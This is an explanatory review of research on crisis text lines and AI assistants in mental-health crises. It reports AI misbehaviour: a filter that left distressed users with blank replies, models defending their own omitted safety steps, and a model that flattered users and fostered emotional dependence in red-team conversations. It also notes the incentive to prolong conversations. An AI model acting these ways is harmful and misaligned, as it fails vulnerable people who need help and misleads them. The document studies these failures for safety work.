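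A program used the counsellor's last message to label conversations that the texter had left. It searched for the standard phrases that counsellors use when a texter goes quiet, and also counted conversations that ended with an unanswered question from the counsellor.

The standard phrases are probably a good sign that someone has stopped replying, but an unanswered question is less reliable. If a texter says they have to go and doesn't answer when the counsellor asks whether they will be with anyone tonight, the rule counts a premature departure. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, a young adult called Taylor liked being able to send "stop" at any time without feeling guilty. The rule could also count that deliberate exit as a premature departure if the counsellor had just asked a question.

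The label for success is much narrower. A conversation counted only if the texter said in a survey afterwards that the counsellor had helped. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives figures for the same service, based on counsellors who had taken at least 80 conversations. Texters rated 29% of these conversations, and 87% of the ratings were positive, so only about 25% of the conversations would have counted as successes. Another 28% ended in departure. Nearly half would therefore have been in neither group, and the forecaster was trained on no conversations of that kind.

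This makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the two groups are unusually different. It also means the forecaster may partly be recognising the kind of person who fills in a survey.

### The problem of length

Zhang and colleagues found that conversations that ended in departure averaged 20.0 messages, compared with 28.4 for those that closed properly. This is unsurprising, since people who leave early have less time to write. A forecaster could do fairly well just by counting messages.

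Nguyen and colleagues prevented this by pairing each departure with a successful conversation of the same length. They also cut the last three messages from both, which removed most explicit goodbyes. But pairing by length creates a different clue. A successful conversation of 20 messages is complete, while one that the texter left after 20 messages may have stopped during exploration. The forecaster might tell them apart by how far each has progressed. If so, a simulated reply about next steps could lower the forecast because it sounds like the end of a conversation, even if the texter isn't ready for it.

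Crisis Text Line researchers Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) report in *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions* that two simpler signs, slow responses and short messages from the texter, predict departure. These could indicate dissatisfaction, but someone on a bus might also write slowly and briefly. The team next plans to study the different reasons texters leave.

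### How many alarms would be false?

The forecaster would be less reliable in everyday use than its 73% accuracy suggests, because half of its training conversations ended in departure, compared with 28% of real ones. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 typical conversations if it were right 73% of the time both for those that end in departure and for those that don't.

| | Forecast: will leave | Forecast: will stay | Total |
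|---|---|---|---|
| Texter leaves | 204 | 76 | 280 |
| Texter stays | 194 | 526 | 720 |
| Total | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

Almost half of the alarms would be false. Predicting that everyone would stay would be right 72% of the time, but it would never identify anyone who needed attention. The real results could be worse, because the 720 include many people who never rated their conversation, and nobody has tested the forecaster on such people.

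The accuracy figure is also a poor measure of how well a forecaster judges individual moments. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* that the usual scoring method counts a single alarm at any point as a prediction for the whole conversation. A forecaster that raises an alarm at the fifth message and withdraws it at the seventh is scored the same as one that never withdraws it. The pivotal score, however, depends on how the forecast changes from one reply to the next.

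Tran and colleagues tested how well 13 models could predict whether someone in an online argument would make a personal attack. Two of the best models had nearly the same accuracy, at 71.0% and 70.7%, but differed in how well they corrected themselves. The researchers measured self-correction as the share of conversations where a model rightly withdrew an alarm minus the share where it wrongly did so. The first model scored 1.8 percentage points and the second scored 2.9.

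### Knowing when to wait

Forecasters may also mistake temporary tension for a sign that a conversation will end badly. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) traces this to how they are trained. Each conversation is labeled only by how it ended, and forecasters usually learn from a snapshot taken near the end. They therefore learn to detect immediate tension better than they learn how conversations recover. In the online arguments studied, 61% of the leading model's alarms came just before its own estimate of tension fell.

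This could be a serious problem on a crisis line. At Open Up, most conversations grew more negative before they improved, as people described what was wrong. A forecaster that treated this normal low point as a warning would raise many false alarms.

People seem to be better at waiting before they raise an alarm. Nine volunteers read the online arguments one comment at a time and tried to raise an alarm before any personal attack. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the arguments that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample. But they caught 55.6% of the attacks, far fewer than the model usually does.

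Kim and colleagues tried to make the model delay its alarms in a similar way. Before raising an alarm, their system simulates ten possible next comments and waits if at least eight of them bring the forecast back below the threshold. This cut the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, but it also cut the share of attacks caught from 76.1% to 68.4%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%. In a sample of 100 civil arguments and 100 hostile ones, that would mean about eight fewer false alarms and eight more missed attacks.

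On a forum, that may be a good trade. On a crisis line, missing someone in danger who is about to leave could be much worse than asking a supervisor to check a conversation unnecessarily, but supervisors would learn to ignore the alarms if too many were false. Kim and colleagues haven't tested the system on crisis conversations.

### Finding where a conversation went wrong

The pivotal score looks ahead to a reply that nobody has sent yet. *Adapting from Downturns*, published in September 2026, uses the same kind of forecaster to look back at conversations that ended badly. It defines a downturn as the counsellor's reply after which the forecast chance of departure rose the most:

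rise = forecast after the texter's next message − forecast before the counsellor's reply

Suppose the forecasts after five successive texter messages are 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70. The changes are +0.05, +0.25, −0.05 and +0.15, so the downturn is the counsellor's reply between the second and third messages.

That doesn't prove the reply was a mistake. The texter might have written in their third message that their brother had just walked in, which would raise the forecast however good the reply was. Every conversation that ends badly also has a downturn by definition, even if it got worse very gradually.

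The language model that grades the endings reads only the last six turns. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a bad ending. An author compared 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, and agreed with the model about which had ended better in 47 of them. This suggests that the model can identify large differences, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell a 2 from a 3.

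Texters' messages just before downturns often mentioned wanting to die, having a lot going on or needing someone to talk to. The phrase most strongly associated with downturns, though, was "my name is", which suggests that many downturns happen near the start of a conversation. Openings may be that important, or the forecast may move more when it is based on only a few messages. In one of the six types of downturn the researchers identified, texters often asked whether they were talking to a real person.

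### Do counsellors get better with experience?

The researchers wanted to know whether the way counsellors handle downturns could show who would improve. They first checked whether counsellors differ consistently. They averaged each counsellor's scores separately for the first 25 even-numbered and first 25 odd-numbered conversations. The correlation between the two averages was 0.45, compared with almost zero when they paired averages from different counsellors.

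So counsellors do have consistent tendencies, but their averages are still noisy. A correlation of 0.45 between two halves implies, by a standard formula, a reliability of about 0.62 for all 50 conversations. This means that, roughly, more than a third of the variation between counsellors' averages would be chance.

To measure improvement, the researchers compared counsellors' first 50 conversations with their latest 50. They included only counsellors with at least 125 conversations, who had been on the platform for an average of 20 months. Scores rose overall, but not for 36% of counsellors. Some of that 36% had probably improved and then had an unlucky run of conversations, while some counsellors whose scores rose may just have been lucky. If nobody had changed, about half would have scored lower the second time. Most volunteers left before their 125th conversation, so the figure doesn't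 cover them.

### Predicting who will improve

The researchers then tried to predict improvement from the first 50 conversations alone. They compared the quarter of counsellors who improved most with the quarter who improved least, and paired people with similar early scores so that a model couldn't succeed just by picking out those who had started badly.

For each early downturn, a program finds a later moment when a texter wrote something similar. A language model summarises how the counsellor's replies changed, and a classifier uses the summary to predict whether the counsellor will improve. The researchers trained the summariser with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when its summary made the classifier more confident of the right answer. The summariser compared early replies with much later ones during training, but for prediction it used only changes within the first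 50 conversations.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early average score alone | 56.7% |
| Messages from all early conversations | 56.9% |
| Messages from early conversations that ended badly | 57.5% |
| Messages at early downturns | 60.3% |
| Changes in how the counsellor handled similar moments | 61.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test group had about 300 counsellors, so the full method got about 13 more right than the best approach that ignored downturns, and only about five more than a model that read the messages at downturns without looking for changes. With a group this small, chance could shift any method's accuracy by five or six percentage points either way. The task also left out the middle half of counsellors, whose progress would be harder to predict.

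Even when the method could compare a counsellor's early replies with their latest ones, its classification of who had improved was correct only 65.1% of the time. Much of the improvement may lie outside the replies it used, or chance may have put many counsellors in the wrong group.

The sample summaries don't offer a simple lesson either. One counsellor who improved had at first responded to a suicidal texter by praising their openness and asking for their name, but later asked what had happened to make them feel that way. According to the summaries, this counsellor became more proactive in seeking clarification, while another, who didn't improve, became "more direct and questioning" but also more distant. Both had begun to ask more, so the difference probably lies in what they asked and how warmly.

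The researchers want services to use predictions like these to offer extra support, but they say the method isn't ready for real decisions. Its accuracy was 61.9%, so it would misclassify nearly four in ten counsellors even in this simplified test.

### Would a different reply have changed the ending?

Neither the pivotal score nor the work on downturns shows that a counsellor's reply caused a texter to stay or leave. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled experiments. As with counselling styles, the texter's state could explain both the counsellor's reply and how the conversation ended.

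*Adapting from Downturns* partly answers this concern by noting that Crisis Text Line assigns texters to counsellors at random. But Zhang and colleagues explain that the assignment is random only within a shift, and counsellors choose their shifts. Conversations involve suicidal thoughts more often in the morning than in the afternoon (28% versus 22%). Texters are also more likely to stay until a proper close between midnight and 6 a.m. than between noon and 6 p.m. (75% versus 68%). A counsellor who always works nights could therefore look better than an equally skilled one who works afternoons. Even within a shift, the service gives priority to texters who are clearly suicidal.

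To deal with these problems, Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only with others on the same shift. They also measured each counsellor's habits in one set of conversations and the outcomes in another, so that an easy texter couldn't affect both. Most of the apparent link between a more positive tone and better results then disappeared. Counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose wording was closer to the texter's, still tended to get better ratings.

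Departure was much harder to predict than ratings. The researchers predicted which of two counsellors on the same shift would do better, based on their habits in earlier conversations. They were right 56.6% of the time for ratings but only 50.8% for proper closure, barely better than chance. Predictions based on counsellors' past closure rates were only slightly more accurate, at 51.6%.

This doesn't quite contradict the correlation of 0.45. That figure used a broader score, which also reflects how calm and supported the texter seemed, and it didn't compare counsellors within shifts. Each counsellor also takes only a few conversations in a shift, so chance has a large effect on who does better. Even so, the result suggests that whether texters leave depends a great deal on them and their circumstances. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016)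 could to some extent tell good conversations from bad ones after the first fifth of the conversation. When they added the texter's words to a model based only on the counsellor's, its performance score rose from 0.652 to 0.708.

A service could test pivotal moments directly by showing counsellors an alert at a random half of the high-scoring ones. Everyone would still get the usual help. If fewer texters left after the moments with alerts than after those without, that would be good evidence that the alerts had an effect. The service would also need to ask people how they felt afterwards, because a counsellor could reduce departures by making it harder to leave. The same risk would arise if a developer used the forecaster to reward an AI assistant.

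## When is it the helper, human or AI, who ends the conversation?

Counsellors sometimes end conversations before the person is ready, usually because time has run out or they think another service should take over. AI assistants have no queue, but they can in effect end a conversation early by refusing to discuss suicide or by replying with only a phone number. In recent tests, leading assistants mostly kept talking and offered some way to reach human help. It is much less clear whether people use that help. In one small study of an automated tool that promoted crisis lines, nobody reported contacting one afterwards.

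### Time limits and unwanted links

Abrupt endings are among the most common complaints about Shout. Mental Health Innovations, the charity that runs the service, used machine learning to look for explanations in the conversations that prompted these complaints.

Volunteers often mentioned the time limit only shortly before closing the conversation, sometimes after sending several messages to check whether the texter was still there. A texter who doesn't know about the limit may spend most of the hour working up to what they wanted to say. The charity now encourages volunteers to explain the limit at the start, and to say that they will close the conversation if the texter goes quiet for a while, so that texters can decide how to use the time they have.

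The other pattern involved links to websites, apps and other services. Some volunteers pressed links on texters who didn't want them, or used links to get out of difficult conversations, saying they would leave the texter to explore them. Shout's guidelines ask volunteers to check how the texter is feeling after sharing a resource and before closing the conversation. The charity responded with a month of videos and workshops on letting texters choose their support and on closing conversations warmly, together with the texter.

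Useful advice and resources were among the main themes of Shout's positive feedback, so links can be helpful. But a link can become a dismissal if the volunteer doesn't stay to talk about it.

The charity doesn't report how common either pattern was, or whether complaints fell after the changes. It looked for explanations in conversations people had complained about, but volunteers may disclose the limit late just as often in conversations that drew no complaints. Comparing the two groups would show how much the timing matters.

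### Dutch chats that didn't help

A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied chats at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch service that tested motivational interviewing. Before and after the chat, 6,903 people answered nine questions about topics such as hopelessness, feeling trapped and wanting to live. The researchers counted a chat as improved if the person's total score was better afterwards, and as unimproved if it was the same or worse.

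The researchers trained a model to predict the result from the text of the chat. To find which of the counsellor's messages mattered most to the prediction, they removed messages one at a time and measured the change, and they also looked at how much weight the model gave each message. Two psychologists from the helpline then read the most influential messages.

| Unimproved chats | Improved chats |
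|---|---|
| The counsellor ended the chat early and pointed the person elsewhere (the most common situation) | The counsellor offered praise, empathy and encouragement |
| The counsellor replied slowly while handling several chats | The counsellor thought along with the person and suggested concrete steps |
| The counsellor sent stock messages and lists, or didn't seem to listen | Less often, the counsellor asked open questions or asked what the person wanted to do |

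In one unimproved chat, the counsellor wrote that "Our chat is exclusively for people with suicidal thoughts" and suggested other helplines. In another, the counsellor listed several ways of coping, including distraction, sport and relaxation exercises. A counsellor in an improved chat also mentioned relaxation exercises, but asked whether the person knew any and explained that they can help with panic attacks. The advice was much the same, but only the counsellor in the improved chat fitted it to the person. Users of other text services complained of similarly robotic replies.

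The model classified only 68% of chats correctly, compared with about half for guessing. The psychologists also saw messages only from chats that the model had classified correctly and confidently, so the table describes the clearest cases, not typical ones.

Early redirection may be more a sign of a poor outcome than a cause of it. Counsellors ended some chats because the person was in an unsafe situation, and someone who needs emergency services would probably score badly whatever the counsellor wrote. A person who isn't suicidal may start with a fairly good score and have little room to improve, and Salmi and colleagues excluded only those who already had the best possible score. They also warn that an influential message may result from something earlier in the chat. For example, counsellors often thanked the person for a compliment in chats where the person's score improved.

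Slow replies are a more plausible cause, because a counsellor's workload depends mostly on how many other people are waiting. Salmi and colleagues draw modest advice from the study. They suggest that counsellors keep acknowledging a person's feelings while redirecting them, build some rapport before using a stock message, and be open about using one.

### Five ways for an assistant to step back

People often describe an assistant as having "just given a hotline number", but that can mean several things.

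| What the assistant or its software does | What the person sees | Can they go on talking? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | A statement that it can't help with this | Yes, though it may refuse again |
| Sends a hotline message instead of a reply | A number, with no response to what they wrote | Yes, but nothing invites them to |
| Includes a hotline message in a reply | A response to what they wrote, and a number | Yes |
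| Shows an automatic banner | A notice that appears separately from the reply | Yes |
| Closes the chat | A notice that the chat is over | Not in that chat |

The second and last are helper-ended conversations, unless the person was ready to stop. Whether a refusal is one depends on what the assistant refuses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, then to steer towards a safer response and show local crisis resources. An assistant can withhold those instructions and still ask what has happened, whereas refusing to talk about suicidal feelings at all is much closer to hanging up.

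A crisis banner doesn't change the chatbot's reply, but software has to detect the risk before it can show one. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review published by an app maker, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that people can also easily ignore these messages.

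A developer might also end conversations without meaning to. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use. The suggestion is sensible for someone who has been chatting idly for hours, but a person who has just disclosed something painful could take it as a request to leave.

### What 25 models did

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. The research it covers appears to be *DistressBench*, a test of 25 models that Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI published the same month. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and decided what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models then judged the replies. The table gives the share of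 the clinicians' requirements that the tested models met in six areas, weighted by importance.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer specific resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

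Blanket refusal no longer seems to be the main problem. Models didn't refuse outright even when the user's intent to cause harm was explicit. Several were reliably compassionate but did less than half of what the clinicians wanted them to do to calm the situation.

The most widely reported result is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had specified. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, using a language model for most of the coding, and found that in most of them the model still offered some kind of help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly takes the result to mean that in about 35% of test conversations, models recognised that a user was suicidal and didn't direct them to a hotline.

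| Conversations with a missed resource step | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| No route that fitted the level of risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

In most of the conversations with a missed step, the model gave guidance that was incomplete or too general. If every conversation without a missed step offered some route to help, only about 2% of the recognised crises got none (35.3% × 5.5%). That could still be many people at ChatGPT's scale, but it is a very different problem from one in three.

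Some replies may have been wrongly counted as failures because the judges scored only the last reply in each conversation. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had already offered a way to get help and didn't repeat it at the end. A counsellor who had given someone a phone number two messages earlier wouldn't necessarily give it again.

The models often defended their omissions. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply next to one that met a requirement it had missed, and asked which was better. The models mostly preferred their own, even though they could usually identify the other reply as the one that met the requirement once they had read it. Where the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations defended leaving it out. These results don't show why the models left things out, and Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the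 clinicians were right. According to Platformer, the clinicians who advised OpenAI also disagreed with one another, in up to 29% of cases, about whether ChatGPT had replied well.

### When no reply comes

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). A later version, Fable 5.1, did so in 1.7%, and most of the other models never did.

A filter almost certainly caused the blank replies. They came back in about 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 for a real answer, and the records included a content-filter flag. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, so people who use Claude's own app may have a different experience. The 7.5% is an upper estimate, because one blank usually led to another in the same conversation.

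The filter blocked some kinds of distress far more often than others. Fable 5's final reply was blank in 34.2% of attempts at conversations in the "escalation pattern" category and 15.3% of those about uncontrolled anger, but in only 0.8% of those about suicidal thoughts or suicide planning. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacted to hostility rather than danger. However, when they grouped conversations by stage instead of subject, the final reply was blank 17.8% of the time when the user was planning some kind of harm, compared with 2.4% when the user was only thinking about it. The filter may have been reacting partly to plans that involved other people.

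Silence is probably the worst way to end a conversation with someone who is agitated and frightened, because they don't even get a phone number. But a model that goes silent would pass a test that only checks whether it avoids harmful content.

Empty replies can also make a comparison between models misleading. Rein and colleagues score an empty reply as zero, and on that basis Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5, by 71.6% to 69.4%. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 did better, by 74.9% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall because it gave fewer empty replies.

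### What the companies and the law require

Since 2024, OpenAI has asked its models not to change the subject or leave the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. This rule appeared in the first version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had made other goals more explicit, including respect for users' real-world relationships and closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

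The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, so that models can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice.

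Anthropic is unusual in letting some of its models end a chat. In August 2025 it announced that some Claude models could do this in its consumer apps, as a last resort when a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for harmful content. It directed Claude not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose chat Claude has ended can start another immediately.

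The exception is clearly right, but Claude can apply it only if it notices the risk. That will be hardest when the person in danger is also abusive, and people in crisis are sometimes rude. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants it to behave, also says Claude should always be willing to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Businesses that use Claude can't remove this protection, even if they restrict Claude to, say, questions about phone bills.

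US state laws on companion chatbots, which are programs designed for ongoing, humanlike relationships, set a similar minimum. Moen counts two laws, passed in California and New York in 2025, that require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to crisis services.

Neither law requires the chatbot to stop talking. But a company that wants to be sure of complying might send a standard referral notice at the first mention of suicide without considering what should happen next. Starting in July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many of these notices they issued in the past year. That figure won't show how many of the people referred reached anyone.

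### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI also began introducing Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult they know. The company may alert that contact if the user seems to be in serious danger. The contact has a week to accept the invitation.

If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

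Unlike a hotline number, ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature doesn't depend on the user to make the call. It isn't fast, though. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour, while 988 callers wait about half a minute on average for a counsellor. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be available when the message arrives.

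Trusted Contact also can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. When NPR tested it in September 2026, neither the reporter nor her editor, both existing users, had seen a prompt about it, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account. She asked ChatGPT about it by voice, and it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems to be in distress. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers. NPR's test was informal and involved only a handful of people, but it seems unlikely that many users would find a setting nobody had told them about.

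Experts had mixed views. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it easy to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in focus groups she ran with colleagues had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. They may therefore be the least willing to name a friend.

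The warning that ChatGPT may alert a contact could also make some users stop talking or play down what they have said. Researchers who monitor people with suicidal thoughts have the same worry about intervening when a participant reports high risk, and the evidence on whether people then hide their feelings is mixed. OpenAI could check by comparing what users write before and after the warning. Omitting the warning would be worse, though, because OpenAI would then be contacting people's friends without users' knowledge.

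### Do people use the number?

A referral helps only if the person follows up on it. Among the Lifeline callers in the 2007 studies, only about a third of those given a mental health referral had acted on it within three weeks, even though the referral came from a person. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has raised similar doubts about who follows through on referrals from chatbots.

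In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tested whether an automated message could get people to contact a crisis service. ResourceBot follows fixed rules and doesn't generate its own text. It asks whether the person is having a hard time and offers services to call or text. It then asks what might stop them from using one and responds to the obstacle they choose. For instance, if someone says they can handle things alone, it shows a short explanation meant to change their mind.

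The researchers recruited 74 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot appeared on their phone, at most once a day.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Times ResourceBot appeared | 221, to 36 people |
| Times someone opened it and submitted a response | 192 (87%) |
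| Follow-up surveys completed, an hour later | 165 |
| Follow-up surveys that reported using a crisis service | 0 |

Participants clearly saw the messages and didn't ignore them. They also opened the details of a service about 200 times from the app's permanent list of crisis services. A developer who counted taps on a hotline link would have thought the tool was working well.

Zero out of 165 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surveys came from at most 35 people. With so few people, the true share who would contact a service could be as high as about 8%. The threshold for showing the message was also low, so some participants weren't in a crisis when it appeared. But nearly half of the responses came from people with higher intent, and they were no keener on the services. The follow-up came after only an hour, so it would have missed anyone who called later. In separate daily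 surveys, three participants reported using some kind of crisis resource during the study, and one of them had called a crisis line.

An earlier trial of a similar message on a social media platform, much larger than the ResourceBot study, found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. It tested people at a single point in time. Many people in the ResourceBot study had already formed an opinion of crisis lines. A third had called one before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average.

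That is far lower than the 97.7% of Lifeline callers who told interviewers that their call had helped. Both samples were skewed, in opposite directions. The Lifeline study left out people who hung up partway through, while the ResourceBot study recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts and who may have contacted a line years earlier. Neither figure describes the average caller, but an assistant will meet many people like those in the ResourceBot study.

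At the start of the study, participants chose from a list of reasons they might not call or text a crisis line in future.

| Reason (people could choose several) | Participants, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| They wouldn't help | 49 |
| I can handle things on my own | 26 |
| No police | 17 |
| Too much time or effort | 12 |
| No professionals | 12 |

An assistant could address some of these by asking what happened the last time the person called, explaining when a crisis line would involve the police, or offering the kind of service people prefer. When ResourceBot asked, people chose text services over phone services by 81 to 19, so an assistant that gives only a phone number is offering many people the option they like less. These steps take several messages, so an assistant can't do them if it shows a hotline notice instead of replying.

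### The case for referring early

Referral is still useful, because a crisis line can send an ambulance or ring back the next morning and an assistant can't. A person in immediate danger needs someone who can act, however well the assistant talks. In September 2025, OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement because of privacy concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

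An assistant may also underestimate the danger someone is in. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, for which clinicians designed 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. An assistant that mentions human help only once it is sure of the danger will do so too late for some people.

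Long conversations can also go wrong in ways that short ones don't. Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw one of Google's smaller models into unsafe behaviour and succeeded in 18. The most common problem was that the model flattered or agreed with the user instead of responding to the crisis, and in ten conversations it encouraged emotional dependence. Because the testers were trying to cause these failures, the figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The conversations do show that staying with a person doesn't protect them if the assistant just goes along with whatever they say.

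Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages. NPR reports that ChatGPT did recommend 988, though nobody knows whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. One case can't show whether her mother is right, and Rottenberg used an older version of ChatGPT. But this concern is the most serious objection to an assistant that listens well, because such an assistant may give people just enough relief to put off telling anyone who could do more.

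Another reason to mention a crisis line early is that, according to research on departures, people often leave text conversations without warning. If an assistant saves the number for the end, some people who need it will never see it.

These are good reasons to refer people promptly, but most of them don't require the assistant to stop talking, because it can give a number and respond to the person in the same message. Stopping would help only if it made people more likely to contact someone else. Suppose that 5 in 100 people contact a crisis line if the assistant gives them a number and keeps talking, and 10 in 100 do if it stops after giving the number. Five more people would then reach a counsellor, but 90 would have neither a counsellor nor the assistant. These figures are hypothetical, and neither ResourceBot nor *DistressBench* tested the difference. Stopping would be easier to justify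 if the five were in immediate danger and the 90 were not. But even when counsellors send emergency services, they often try to keep the person on the line until someone arrives.

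## Which findings carry over to AI assistants?

Some crisis line findings depend on conditions that don't hold for an AI assistant. One way to sort the findings is to identify the condition each one depends on and check whether it holds for an assistant. If it does, the finding will probably carry over, and if it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the same result. If the condition holds only in part, or nobody knows whether it holds, it is uncertain whether the finding carries over.

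Shout's volunteers now explain the time limit at the start of a conversation so that the end doesn't come as a shock. This practice doesn't carry over to an AI assistant that has no time limit.

### Six findings put to the test

| Finding from crisis lines | Condition behind it | Does the condition hold for an assistant? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature departure signals a worse session | People customarily say goodbye | No. People often stop typing once they have an answer | Unlikely |
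| Stock replies and early redirection go with no improvement | The person wants a response to what they wrote | Yes. Some users describe the same frustration | Likely |
| Collaborative problem-solving helps | The helper grasps the whole problem and will question a bad plan | Partly. Assistants can miss scattered signs of distress and agree too readily | Uncertain |
| Stating limits at the start prevents a sense of being cut off | The conversation has a time limit and a clear start | Mostly not. There is no shift end, and a crisis may emerge halfway through another task | Unlikely |
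| Some moments matter more than others | One reply can change the outcome, and the service can see the outcome | Partly. Replies matter, but the outcome is often invisible and risk can build over weeks | Uncertain |
| Repeat contact is ambiguous | People return because the help was good, because they still need it, or both | Yes. They also return for unrelated tasks | Likely |

These grades are only about transfer. Weak evidence from crisis lines doesn't become stronger because the same condition holds for assistants.

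### How people arrive and leave

Someone who texts a crisis line has decided to ask for help, but many people who confide in an assistant never make that decision. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary to study 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Most had started with work, school or planning and gradually moved on to personal matters. One participant, who noticed the change only when a conversation left them upset, said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

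A conversation like this has no obvious opening at which to explain limits, and a notice shown at sign-up might be months old by the time it matters. Some of an assistant's limits, such as being unable to send an ambulance, are worth explaining when the subject turns serious. The Shout finding would apply more directly to an assistant with a message cap, because the cap could cut someone off in the middle of a disclosure.

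A missing goodbye is also less informative in conversations with AI assistants. More than half of Open Up's users completed their sessions, so leaving without a goodbye carries some information there. People who ask an assistant about a recipe or a panic attack may read the answer and close the app, and they can resume the chat the next day. By the crisis line definition, a large share of good conversations would count as premature departures.

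This also makes pivotal moments harder to find. The Crisis Text Line method depends on forecasting whether someone will leave, but for an assistant, that forecast would be a poor guide to how the person is doing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbot safety, argues that risk often builds over long use, through lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, without a single tipping point. Some replies probably still matter far more than others, especially after someone first mentions suicide, but a developer would need to forecast a different outcome to identify them.

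### No queue and no ambulance

An AI assistant has no queue and no end of shift, so its maker has no need to ration time. The maker may even have an incentive to encourage more use, since a company can earn more from people who keep coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't trying to hold people's attention and cared more about being helpful than about time spent.

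Long conversations also use more computing power, which the company pays for, so the people who chat longest aren't necessarily its most profitable customers. Still, the incentive to prolong conversations affects which mistakes an assistant is likely to make. Crisis lines have had to learn how not to end conversations too soon, so their research is much less useful for understanding a helper that gains from prolonging them.

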